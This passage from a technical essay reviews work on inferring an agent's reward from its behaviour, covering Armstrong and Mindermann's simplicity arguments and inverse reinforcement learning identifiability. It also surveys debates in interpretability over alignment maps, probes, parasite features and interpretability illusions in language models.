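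One commenter suggested measuring how much a physical system contributes with a ratio of program lengths. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that outputs a record of a brain's activity given a record of a sandstorm, and the denominator is the length of the shortest program that does so without that record. A ratio near 0 would mean that the sandstorm record contains most of the information needed, and a ratio near 1 that it contributes almost nothing. The commenter worried that the records would have to be in a form that people find natural, which raises the encoding problem again.

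### When the planner is unknown

The counting argument assumed a perfect planner, and the experiments with the triangle allowed only random mistakes. People make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary too. For any reward R, there is then a planner p such that p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy, so we can't infer anything about the reward from the policy alone. A machine designed to help can't avoid the risk this creates by being cautious. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function under which its regret (the shortfall from the best result it could have achieved) is at least half the largest possible regret.

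A preference for simple explanations usually makes inference possible despite results like this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here, because three degenerate solutions also have very short descriptions.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | zero everywhere | wants nothing, and acts as they do regardless |
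| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | indicator reward for π | wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | negative of the indicator reward | wants to do anything else, and always fails |

To show that these pairs are short, they use six basic operations, each of which should need only a short program in any reasonable language:

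1. Turn a planner p into the pair (p, 0).
2. Turn a reward R into the pair (greedy planner, R).
3. Turn a pair (p, R) into the policy p(R).
4. Turn a pair (p, R) into (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward as its negative.
5. Turn a policy into its indifferent planner.
6. Turn a policy into its indicator reward.

Applying operations 3, 5 and 1 in turn to any pair that fits π gives the indifferent pair. Operations 3, 6 and 2 give the greedy pair, and operation 4 then turns it into the anti-greedy one. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of these conversions, nor operation 4 alone, ever adds more than c bits to the length of a pair. In a c-reasonable language, converting the shortest pair that fits π adds at most c bits, so all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum length.

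Operation 4 also applies to the correct pair, whatever that is. It reverses the reward and adds at most c bits. Applying it again restores the original, so the lengths of the two versions differ by at most c bits. If the correct account of Ann is that she wants to help her friends and usually succeeds, there is an account of almost the same length in which she wants to harm them and usually fails.

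These proofs are sound, but a pair within c bits of the minimum can still be far less probable than the shortest pair. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, a pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. If the correct pair were the shortest and each degenerate pair were 20 bits longer, the prior would give the degenerate pairs almost no weight. It might also exclude the reversed pair, since "maximise cherries" is shorter than "minimise minus cherries". So Armstrong and Mindermann also need the claim that a reasonable account of a human being is well above the minimum length.

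### Whether a reasonable account is longer

They state this claim as a conjecture and offer three arguments for it. One is that human biases are intricate. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the buyers would have to include the exact size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy also includes all these purchases, so even its shortest description is long. The argument therefore depends on how much longer the full account is.

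A better argument is that a reasonable account contains information that the policy lacks. It implies both what the person does and how far each choice falls short of the best one. (In the degenerate pairs, this shortfall is the same everywhere.) People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle over gambles, the respondents disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the policy settled these questions in some simple way, we might expect more agreement.

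Still, extra information doesn't always take extra bits. For example, a program that calculates a restaurant bill by first adding up the dishes produces the subtotal without any extra code. If the brain combines something like goals with something like flawed planning, the shortest program for a person's policy may already contain a reasonable account of that person's goals and planning.

The remaining argument is that thinkers have spent thousands of years looking for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, without success. This is weak evidence, because nobody has searched through the possible programs in order of length. One critic compares the problem with physics, where the history of the universe also has degenerate explanations, such as an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that ever happens. Physicists haven't finished their search for the laws of nature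 either, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to those laws.

The comparison is useful, but physicists who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have solved most of their problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict what a person would do in every situation, and still has to separate the person's goals from their mistakes before it can help.

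### Counting computing time

The greedy pair has a short description but repeats computation. To choose among four actions, the greedy planner evaluates the indicator reward four times, and each evaluation runs the whole policy to check for a match. A measure that also counts computing time might therefore exclude the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, which add either the running time or its logarithm to the length of the planner and the reward. The indifferent pair counts as simple under both, because its planner ignores the reward and runs the policy once.

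The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also do well on simplicity if the planner can read the program that defines the reward, instead of only querying it for values. The planner can then detect a program of the form "run the policy and compare", skip the comparison and run the policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof. The result for the indifferent pair doesn't require the planner to read the program, and one degenerate pair is enough to cause the problem.

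Limiting the length of the planner or the reward separately doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the shortest possible reward, and the greedy and anti-greedy planners are about as short as planners can be. Requiring the planner and reward to have similar lengths would exclude all three pairs, but we could still describe the person as indifferent in some states and greedy in the others, and divide the states so that the lengths match.

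Kosoy cites Armstrong and Mindermann's argument but concludes the opposite, that behaviour can reveal a utility function. They disagree less than this suggests, because Kosoy's measure in effect fixes the planner. A policy gets credit for a goal only if shorter programs can't achieve that goal equally well. Ann gets no credit for wanting to harm her friends, since a very short program could harm them more than she does. However, Kosoy expects to infer the utility function exactly only as a policy's score approaches infinity, and human scores are far too low for that.

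If the planner is free to vary, a limit on length still excludes most policies, because there are too few short planner-reward pairs to fit most of them, just as there were too few short rewards. But it excludes policies because they are irregular, not because they lack a goal. Any policy that fits a short pair also fits an indifferent pair of nearly the same length, in which the person wants nothing. A short pair is therefore evidence of a pattern in someone's behaviour, but the pattern could be a goal, the opposite goal or a habit.

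## The view that the reading of a network must be restricted

The proof that a network implements every algorithm that solves its task relies on alignment maps that can bend the space of activations in any way. An obvious response is to forbid such maps. On this view, a network implements an algorithm only if a simple map aligns the two. The usual choice is a rotation, which turns the space of activations without changing lengths or angles. Some researchers allow any invertible linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space but keeps straight lines straight.

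The restriction blocks the proof because the proof sends each hybrid code to whichever activations give the answer we want, and a linear map leaves no such choice. Suppose we swap a single number in the recoded list. Write h for the activations of the input we change, and k for those of the input that supplies the new value. The swap turns h into

h + (r · k − r · h) w.

The direction r determines what the map measures, and the direction w determines which way the swap moves the activations. Both are fixed across all pairs of inputs, so we can't adjust them case by case. For a rotation, r and w are the same direction.

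### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis gives a reason to choose linear maps. It holds that networks encode features, such as the gender of a noun, as directions or flat subspaces in activation space. These directions need not line up with individual neurons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a wide range of studies that support the hypothesis.

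The design of transformers also makes it plausible that training favours features a matrix can pick out. An attention head, which moves information between positions in a text, first rescales the activations and then multiplies them by a matrix. In a trained model the rescaling varies little from input to input, so the whole step is close to linear. The inner activations of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately, affect the rest of the model only through multiplication by a matrix. This argument is not a proof, because non-linear steps follow, and several layers together can recover features that no single matrix would isolate.

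Joshua Engels and colleagues found an exception in some language models, which arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear map can find the plane that contains the circle, but no single direction represents the day. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a more serious exception in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence. These networks distinguish the positions in the sequence by the size of the activations, not their direction, so the items have no separate subspaces for a linear map to find. A network may therefore be running an algorithm even if a linear map fails to find it.

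### The earlier debate about probes

Researchers using probes had already argued about how flexible a reading should be. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. People often took a probe's success as evidence that the network had learned grammar.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang pointed out that the probe might have learned the task itself. They proposed control tasks, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label. The network can't have learned labels invented after its training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang judged probes by their selectivity, which is their accuracy on the real task minus their accuracy on the control task. Popular probes of ELMo, a language model of the time, were not selective. Probes for parts of speech were slightly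 more accurate on ELMo's first layer but much more selective on its second, so it was unclear which layer represented parts of speech better.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that we should instead use the strongest probe we can, because the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. But then the answer is trivial. A network can't add information about a sentence beyond what the sentence already contains, and it loses none if no two sentences produce the same activations. A strong enough probe can therefore extract anything the input contained. This triviality result for probes uses the same fact about activations as the later theorem about algorithms, which Pimentel co-authored.

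Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested a compromise in the same year. They measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Random labels can take many more bits than parts of speech even when a probe predicts both accurately. Their measure is a simplicity restriction like those on goals, and it treats the probe's strength as a matter of degree.

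Researchers never agreed on how strong a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues later proposed that it should have the same form as the part of the network that would use the information. That limit is principled, but it doesn't establish whether the network uses the information. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that models can encode properties that they don't need for their task. Interventions seemed to provide a test of use, because researchers could change the activations and check whether the output changed too.

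### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that the gap remains even if the maps are linear. Their argument uses two kinds of direction in a network's activations. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property. A steering direction changes the output predictably when we push the activations along it. A parasite feature is an apparent variable that an alignment map creates by linking a discriminative direction to an unrelated steering direction.

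Their thought experiment begins with a language model that correctly continues "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". We copy the model and add one neuron, which is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original and doesn't use gender to choose between "is" and "are". But suppose an alignment map measures the direction halfway between the extra neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping in the value along that direction from a sentence about a woman can then push a sentence about a man towards "are".

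When we add 27 and 64, the ones digits make 11, so we carry one into the tens. Suppose an algorithm has a variable for the carry. If we replace its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

A network might add correctly by some other method. In one of its layers, a number d is 1 for problems with a carry and −1 for the rest, but nothing later depends on d. Another number, s, is 0 for every problem. If s rose above 2, the network would add 10 to its answer, and if s fell below −2, it would subtract 10. The alignment map, which is linear and invertible, recodes d and s as d and s − 1.5d. We then swap the first recoded number.

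| Problem we change | Source of the new value | d and s after the swap | Network's answer | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | −1, −3 | 81 | 81 |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | 1, 3 | 39 | 39 |
| 27 + 64 | 35 + 46 | 1, 0 | 91 | 91 |

The network passes every test, although d plays no part in its calculations.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if the two kinds of input are far enough apart. Let D be the distance that every input keeps from zero along the discriminative direction, on one side or the other, and W the largest difference between two inputs of the same kind. Along the steering direction, let T be the threshold at which the output changes, M the largest distance of any input from zero, and G the smallest distance of any input from a threshold. The condition is

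G / W > (M + T) / (2D).

The map has to magnify the difference between the two kinds enough to change the output, but not magnify the differences within a kind enough to change it. In the example, D is 1, T and G are 2, and M and W are 0 or close to it, so the condition holds easily.

Rotations can't magnify anything. If the two directions are at right angles, a rotation can turn at most half of a difference along one into movement along the other. The theorem for rotations therefore requires D to exceed M + T, and also limits the variation within each kind. In the example, a rotation moves s by only 1, which is too little to create a parasite feature. If d were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, the rotation would move s by 3 and create one.

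### Verb agreement and carrying

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate all the activations and then stretch or shrink the plane formed by two of the recoded numbers.

The first task used Pythia-1b and the nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. All the subjects were singular, as in "The woman next to the counter". Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. Swapping the subject's gender strongly affected the verb in many layers, but less so with pure rotations. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best map multiplied the odds of the target verb by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. But in GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation and the best of the more flexible maps both multiplied the odds by about 12.

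But the nonsensical rule would fail a full test, because it predicts "are" after "The woman next to the counter" even when we swap nothing, while a competent model outputs "is". When both subjects had the same gender, the researchers counted no change as correct, whatever the rule predicted. The experiment therefore shows that maps can link unrelated directions, but not that this rule would pass the full test.

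The result on the second task is harder to dismiss, because Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right and a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed the carry algorithm as a plausible account of how it adds. Rotations had failed to find the carry, but the slightly more flexible maps found it in layer 20, where the model's answers after a swap matched the algorithm's in at least 96.6 per cent of tests.

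Sutter and colleagues then changed the algorithm so that a carry added a number from 1 to 9 to the answer instead of 10. None of these nine versions adds correctly, but the maps found all of them with at least the same accuracy. The researchers also moved the activations to points all over the plane and recorded the answers. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but all of them lay in a neutral area where the answer didn't change. The areas where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay along the other diagonal. By contrast, when the researchers tested a genuine feature, subject-verb agreement in number, the sentences already lay in the area for the correct verb.

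Finally, they deleted the plane from the activations, and accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random planes gave 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent, so this plane may matter slightly more than a random one, but accuracy hardly depends on it. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the deletion alone would be weak evidence, but the nine absurd versions of the algorithm make a strong case that this carry feature is a parasite. The model may still store a real carry variable non-linearly.

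These results are less damaging to the view that only rotations should be allowed. Searches using rotations did not find the carry in Llama, and the theorem for rotations has stricter conditions. But the GPT-2 Medium results suggest that actual models sometimes come close to meeting those conditions.

### Interpretability illusions

Makelov and colleagues had already described a special case, which they call an interpretability illusion. In their toy network, an input x produces three hidden numbers, x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals x, and the third number carries the signal. The first number is disconnected, because it never affects the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

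Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in values from a run on 5. If we swap the third number, the output becomes 5, as we would expect. But the output also becomes 5 if we swap along the direction halfway between the first number and the second, which turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected first number differs between the two runs, so swapping along this direction also changes the dormant second number, which affects the output.

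They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, again on the task of identifying an indirect object. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives away some milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had traced how the model uses the position of the repeated name, and had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction there that seemed to represent the position. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed, measured in log-odds. A figure above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average after the swap.

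| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's inner activations | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, seems to be genuine. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers. This is good evidence that such directions need not reflect anything the MLP has learned. They also found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, where a swap could make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. This may explain why an established method for editing facts works even in layers that don't seem to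 store them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that genuine directions usually have a disconnected part too, because activations can vary with the input in ways that later layers ignore. Even the third number in the toy network fails the test, because the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5 without the disconnected part of its direction.

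That figure depends on leaving the direction shorter after removing the disconnected part. If we restore its length, the swap gives 5, but then the halfway direction also passes. Either way, the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial there, because a rotation of the hidden numbers would make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They base their argument on real models, in which MLPs and attention heads are separate parts with different functions.

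Wu and colleagues also count changing 4.2 per cent of answers as finding nothing, since their own studies often reach much higher figures, such as 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to an answer, and that three parts with an effect of this size would change it reliably. Their argument is reasonable, but the example is less worrying for anyone who accepts only near-perfect scores. The carry feature in Llama is the better counterexample, because its score was near-perfect. Removing disconnected parts wouldn't necessarily exclude parasite features either, because the network may use their discriminative directions for other purposes.

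### Activations outside the natural range

Swaps can also produce activations that no real input would, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough such swaps, some will leave any natural range except a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found that three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

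Activations outside the natural range do not undermine a claim about the output if the difference has no effect on later layers. They can mislead if they activate a pathway that natural inputs do not use. In one example, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and the researchers add the average difference between the classes to the activations for inputs from B. The network then puts them all in A. For one type of input, however, the whole effect comes from a unit that is silent for every natural input. Bringing the altered activations back within the natural range of class A stops the network from putting that input in A. Other changes are harmless in one context but alter the output in another, and nobody can test every context.

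Grant and colleagues propose penalising an alignment map when its swaps produce activations far from natural ones with the same values of the variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the activations closer to the natural distribution without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task, training on closeness alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 per cent in both cases. They acknowledge that closeness makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

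In slides for a talk on this work, Grant and colleagues distinguish claiming to have found a pathway that does something from claiming to have found *the* pathway that does it. This distinction settles much of the argument about illusions. Wu and colleagues are right that a direction which reliably changes the output is a real fact about the network. But saying that the network implements an algorithm means saying how it normally works, which requires the second claim.

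### Ambiguity without rotations

Méloux and colleagues used maps even simpler than rotations. They assigned ranges of particular neurons' activations to 0 and 1, without recoding the activations. They still found more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network that computes "exclusive or".

The researchers searched this network for places where an algorithm might be located, but tried only two algorithms, although 56 formulas of suitable depth compute the same function. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of successful placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The counts of placements and readings are, if anything, too low, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits and any reading of a circuit that spread one gate over several neurons.

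Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. A network with little spare capacity may therefore be less ambiguous, which gives some hope for larger models that have to do many things. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

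Even if only one reading of a network passes, it may still be a parasite.

### Additional tests

Several further tests could supplement a restriction on maps.

| Test | What it would exclude | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the part of the activations that the map found | Features that the network doesn't need | A genuine feature can fail if the network compensates |
| Remove the disconnected part of a direction | Directions that depend on differences which later layers ignore | Genuine directions can fail, and parasite features can pass |
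| Keep swapped activations near their natural range | Many hidden pathways | A parasite feature can steer along a direction that the network normally uses |
| Try the same maps on absurd algorithms | Results from maps that are flexible enough to fit nonsense | Several sensible algorithms can still pass |
| Justify every part left out of the explanation | Circuits that omit something the network uses | One circuit can still have many readings |

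The test with absurd algorithms applies Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions. It is easy to run and needs no theory of how networks store information, so it is probably the first test to add. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier layer can bypass the swap.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test of whether two networks use the same algorithm that doesn't require describing the algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check how often two variants of the same network have more similar activations than one variant from each network. If the networks share an algorithm, this should happen about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

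They tried this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. They used 100 variants of each, and networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting ones. On the task with Mary and John, they compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.92 in one family and 0.73 in the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

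The test would rule out claiming that two networks share an algorithm merely because they give the same answers. But Sun and Toneva had to rely on other researchers' accounts of which parts matter when they made the variants of GPT-2 and Pythia, and those accounts may be ambiguous too. A high score also doesn't show what either network is doing unless we already have a reliable reading of one of them.

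## The view that a model of the decision-maker settles the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann could fit any goal to a person because they let the planner, the model of how the person turns goals into actions, vary along with the reward. Most work on inferring rewards fixes the planner first, which is standard in inverse reinforcement learning and in the branch of economics that estimates preferences from choices. On this view, watching the agent in enough situations should then be enough to determine its reward, apart from harmless differences such as the choice of units.

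### A perfect planner

The simplest model is an agent that always takes the best action for its total reward. Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 which rewards fit such an agent in a single environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition for rewards that depend only on the state where the agent arrives. Let R be the list of those rewards. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and P_a the same table for an agent that always takes action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

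(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists what it is worth to arrive in each state and follow the policy from then on. The condition therefore means that the agent would never gain by taking a different action once and then going back to its policy.

For "settle in A", with rewards *a* and *b* for the two rooms, arriving in A is worth *a*/(1 − γ) and arriving in B is worth *b* + γ*a*/(1 − γ). The difference is *a* − *b*, so the condition is that *a* is at least *b*. Larger environments give more inequalities, and many reward functions usually satisfy all of them.

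### A noisy planner

A perfect planner never makes a bad choice, so we can't tell from its behaviour how bad the other choices were. A noisy one reveals more. In the most common noisy model, the agent gets a bonus for randomness equal to λ times the entropy of its choice, where entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is. The number λ is called the temperature. Let V(s) be the best total the agent can expect from state s, including the bonus, and let E V(s′) be the average of V over the possible next states. The best policy is then

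π(a|s) = exp( [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) − V(s)] / λ ).

Good actions are more likely than bad ones, but every action has some chance. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E V(s′).

If we knew V, we could calculate the reward from the policy. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that we can choose V freely. Whatever number we assign to each state, the reward given by this formula makes the observed policy optimal, and those numbers are the agent's true values under that reward. No other rewards are consistent with the policy. Counting the unknowns agrees with this. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n to choose.

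So this model alone gives no content to the claim that an agent has a reward, because it fits every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability. Similarly, every language model was optimal for some reward under direct preference optimisation. If we set V to zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s), which copies the policy as the indicator reward did.

The table shows three rewards for a noisy version of "settle in A". The machine goes to A, or stays there, 80 per cent of the time from either room. The temperature is 1, γ is 0.9 and V(B) is 0 throughout.

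| | V(A) = 0 | V(A) = 1.54 | V(A) = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.22 | −0.07 | −0.42 |
| Switch in A | −1.61 | −0.07 | −3.61 |
| Stay in B | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Switch in B | −0.22 | −1.61 | 1.58 |
| What the reward favours | ending a step in A | starting a step in A | crossing into A |

Under the third reward, the machine is better off in B than in A. It leaves B because it gets a large payment for crossing, rather like someone who would prefer to be at home but goes out to earn money. (Raising V by the same amount in both rooms adds a constant to all four rewards, which changes nothing of interest.)

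The three rewards differ by what Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell called potential shaping in 1999. Shaping assigns a number to each state. Whenever the agent moves, the number of the state it leaves is subtracted from its reward, and γ times the number of the state it enters is added. Over an endless run these changes cancel, except for the first subtraction, so no route gains an advantage over another. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the result that rewards are identifiable only up to shaping and extends it from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones.

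### A second discount factor or environment

The free numbers enter because the agent's choices mix what it gets now with what it expects later. Anything that changes the mixture can separate the two. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or different environments, and give a test for whether their policies together fix the reward. Suppose two functions w and w̃ satisfy

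w(s) − γ E w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ w̃(s′)

for every state and action, where the marks on the right denote the second agent's discount factor and environment. If this is possible only when at least one of the functions is constant, then at most one reward fits both agents, up to an added constant.

The two-room machine passes this test with any two different discount factors. Let d be w(A) − w(B), and define d̃ likewise. Comparing the two actions in one room gives γd = γ̃d̃. Comparing "stay" in A with "stay" in B gives (1 − γ)d = (1 − γ̃)d̃. Adding the two equations gives d = d̃, so either the discount factors are equal or both functions are constant.

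The next table shows how often the machine would choose "stay" in room A under each reward. The discount factor is 0.9 except in the second row.

| Situation | Favours ending in A | Favours starting in A | Favours crossing into A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 80% | 68% | 90% |
| Last step before a known shutdown | 80% | 50% | 96% |
| Door locked, reward depends on the button | 80% | 50% | 96% |
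| Door locked, reward depends on the move | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The claim about the reward can now also be shown false. Under every reward that fits the original behaviour, the less patient machine should head for A equally often from both rooms. If it heads for A 80 per cent of the time from A but 60 per cent from B, no reward fits both the original behaviour and the new behaviour, so at least one of our assumptions is wrong. We assumed, for example, that both agents have the same reward, which is easy to arrange with a machine but hard to check with two people.

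A known deadline has a similar effect with only one agent, because at the last step there is no future to consider. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kuno Kim and others, proved that a deadline fixes the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, we know the payoff at the end, and the agent's actions have varied enough effects. For the two rooms, two steps are enough. This advantage disappears if the reward may change at every step. For that case, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose the simplest of the rewards consistent with the model, meaning the one that changes least often or the one that needs the fewest underlying features.

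The last two rows of the table depend on an assumption about what the machine is rewarded for. Suppose we lock the door, so that both actions leave the machine where it is. If the machine is rewarded for pressing a particular button in a particular room, its choice of button directly reveals the immediate reward. Cao and colleagues' theorem assumes this when it carries a reward on states and actions into a new environment. But if the machine is rewarded for the move that results, both buttons now earn the same reward, and under all three reward functions the machine presses each with equal probability. No new environment can then distinguish the three, because shaping terms that depend on the resulting moves cancel in every environment, though a change of discount factor still can.

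### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Restricting the reward to states excludes most of this shaping. Cao and colleagues show that few noisy policies fit a reward that depends only on the current state. In the two rooms, a machine with such a reward must head for A equally often from both, so no such reward fits a machine that usually stays where it is. When a state-only reward does fit, the model of the decision-maker makes it unique up to a constant, even in one environment.

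Amin and Singh also assume that rewards depend only on states, but they assume a perfect planner and let an experimenter choose the environments. They call an ambiguity experimental if some other environment would resolve it, and representational if none would. Suppose there are three rooms, A, B and C, and a machine always heads for A. We can't tell whether it prefers B or C, but this ambiguity is experimental because we can lock A and watch where the machine goes. We can then offer it a choice between B for certain and a gamble between A and C, and change the odds until its choice flips. Each choice can halve the range of possible rewards for B, and Amin and Singh prove that a logarithmic number of experiments is enough if any transitions are allowed.

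The remaining ambiguity is representational. When rewards depend on states alone, experiments on a perfect planner can determine everything about the rewards except their scale and zero point, but they can never rule out a constant reward. An indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one with a goal, so no method is guaranteed to recognise indifference without misjudging some agents that do have goals. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right reward only if the agent isn't indifferent.

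If the agent is noisy, we can even infer the scale of its preferences from its choices, though only relative to the temperature. A machine that chooses A 80 per cent of the time has a preference for A of 1.39 times the temperature, and one that chooses A 99 per cent of the time has a preference of 4.6 times the temperature. We can't distinguish a strong preference with a lot of noise from a weak preference with little noise, so researchers usually set the temperature to 1.

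### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that whether a model of the decision-maker is enough depends on what the reward is for. Someone who wants a robot to copy an expert can use any reward that produces the right behaviour, even if it isn't the expert's own, but finding out what a person values requires the actual reward. They work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of the standard models of behaviour. If all the remaining rewards are equivalent for the intended use, we can pick any of them.

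Comparing plans in a fixed environment is one such use. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that the difference in total reward between two policies is the same under every reward that fits the noisy policy, so we can calculate it from the logarithm of the policy without knowing the true reward. For example, under all three rewards in the first table, a machine that starts in A gains 13.9 by staying there forever instead of moving to B and remaining there.

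The same rewards give different answers about where the machine is better off. Being in A rather than B is worth 0 under the first, 1.54 under the second and −2 under the third. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose giving the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. If these were the only three candidates, that answer would be −0.23, with an error of at most 1.77, although none of the candidates implies −0.23. Lazzati and Metelli use the size of this largest error to judge whether the evidence is good enough for the task. Here it isn't, because the error has no limit once we allow every choice of V.

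### The same problem in economics

Economists reached the same equations from a different starting point. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the agent plans perfectly, but at each step every option has a random extra payoff that only the agent can see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that if these payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the agent with a bonus for randomness, so nobody could tell the two agents apart from records of states and actions.

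The two models nevertheless explain differently why the machine leaves room A one time in five. In the economists' version, it had a good reason that we couldn't see. In the other, it likes to be unpredictable, though Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that people value unpredictability for its own sake. Some researchers treat similar noise as error. A helper who believed the machine left by mistake might block the door, while one who believed it had an unseen reason would leave the door open. Fixing the model assumes an answer to why the machine leaves, which Armstrong and Mindermann thought behaviour could not reveal.

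Economists usually remove the freedom in V by fixing the payoff of one action in every state, which they call an anchor. This supplies exactly the n missing numbers. Rawat and Rust warn that the step is "far from innocuous", as the two-room example shows. If staying is worth 0 in either room, the noisy machine must gain 13.9 by crossing into A and lose 13.9 by crossing back. If switching is worth 0 instead, it must gain 0.73 by staying in A and lose 0.73 by staying in B. Both rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly. But if the discount factor changes to 0.5, the first reward predicts that the machine will choose A 99.9 per cent of the time, and the second predicts 75 per cent.

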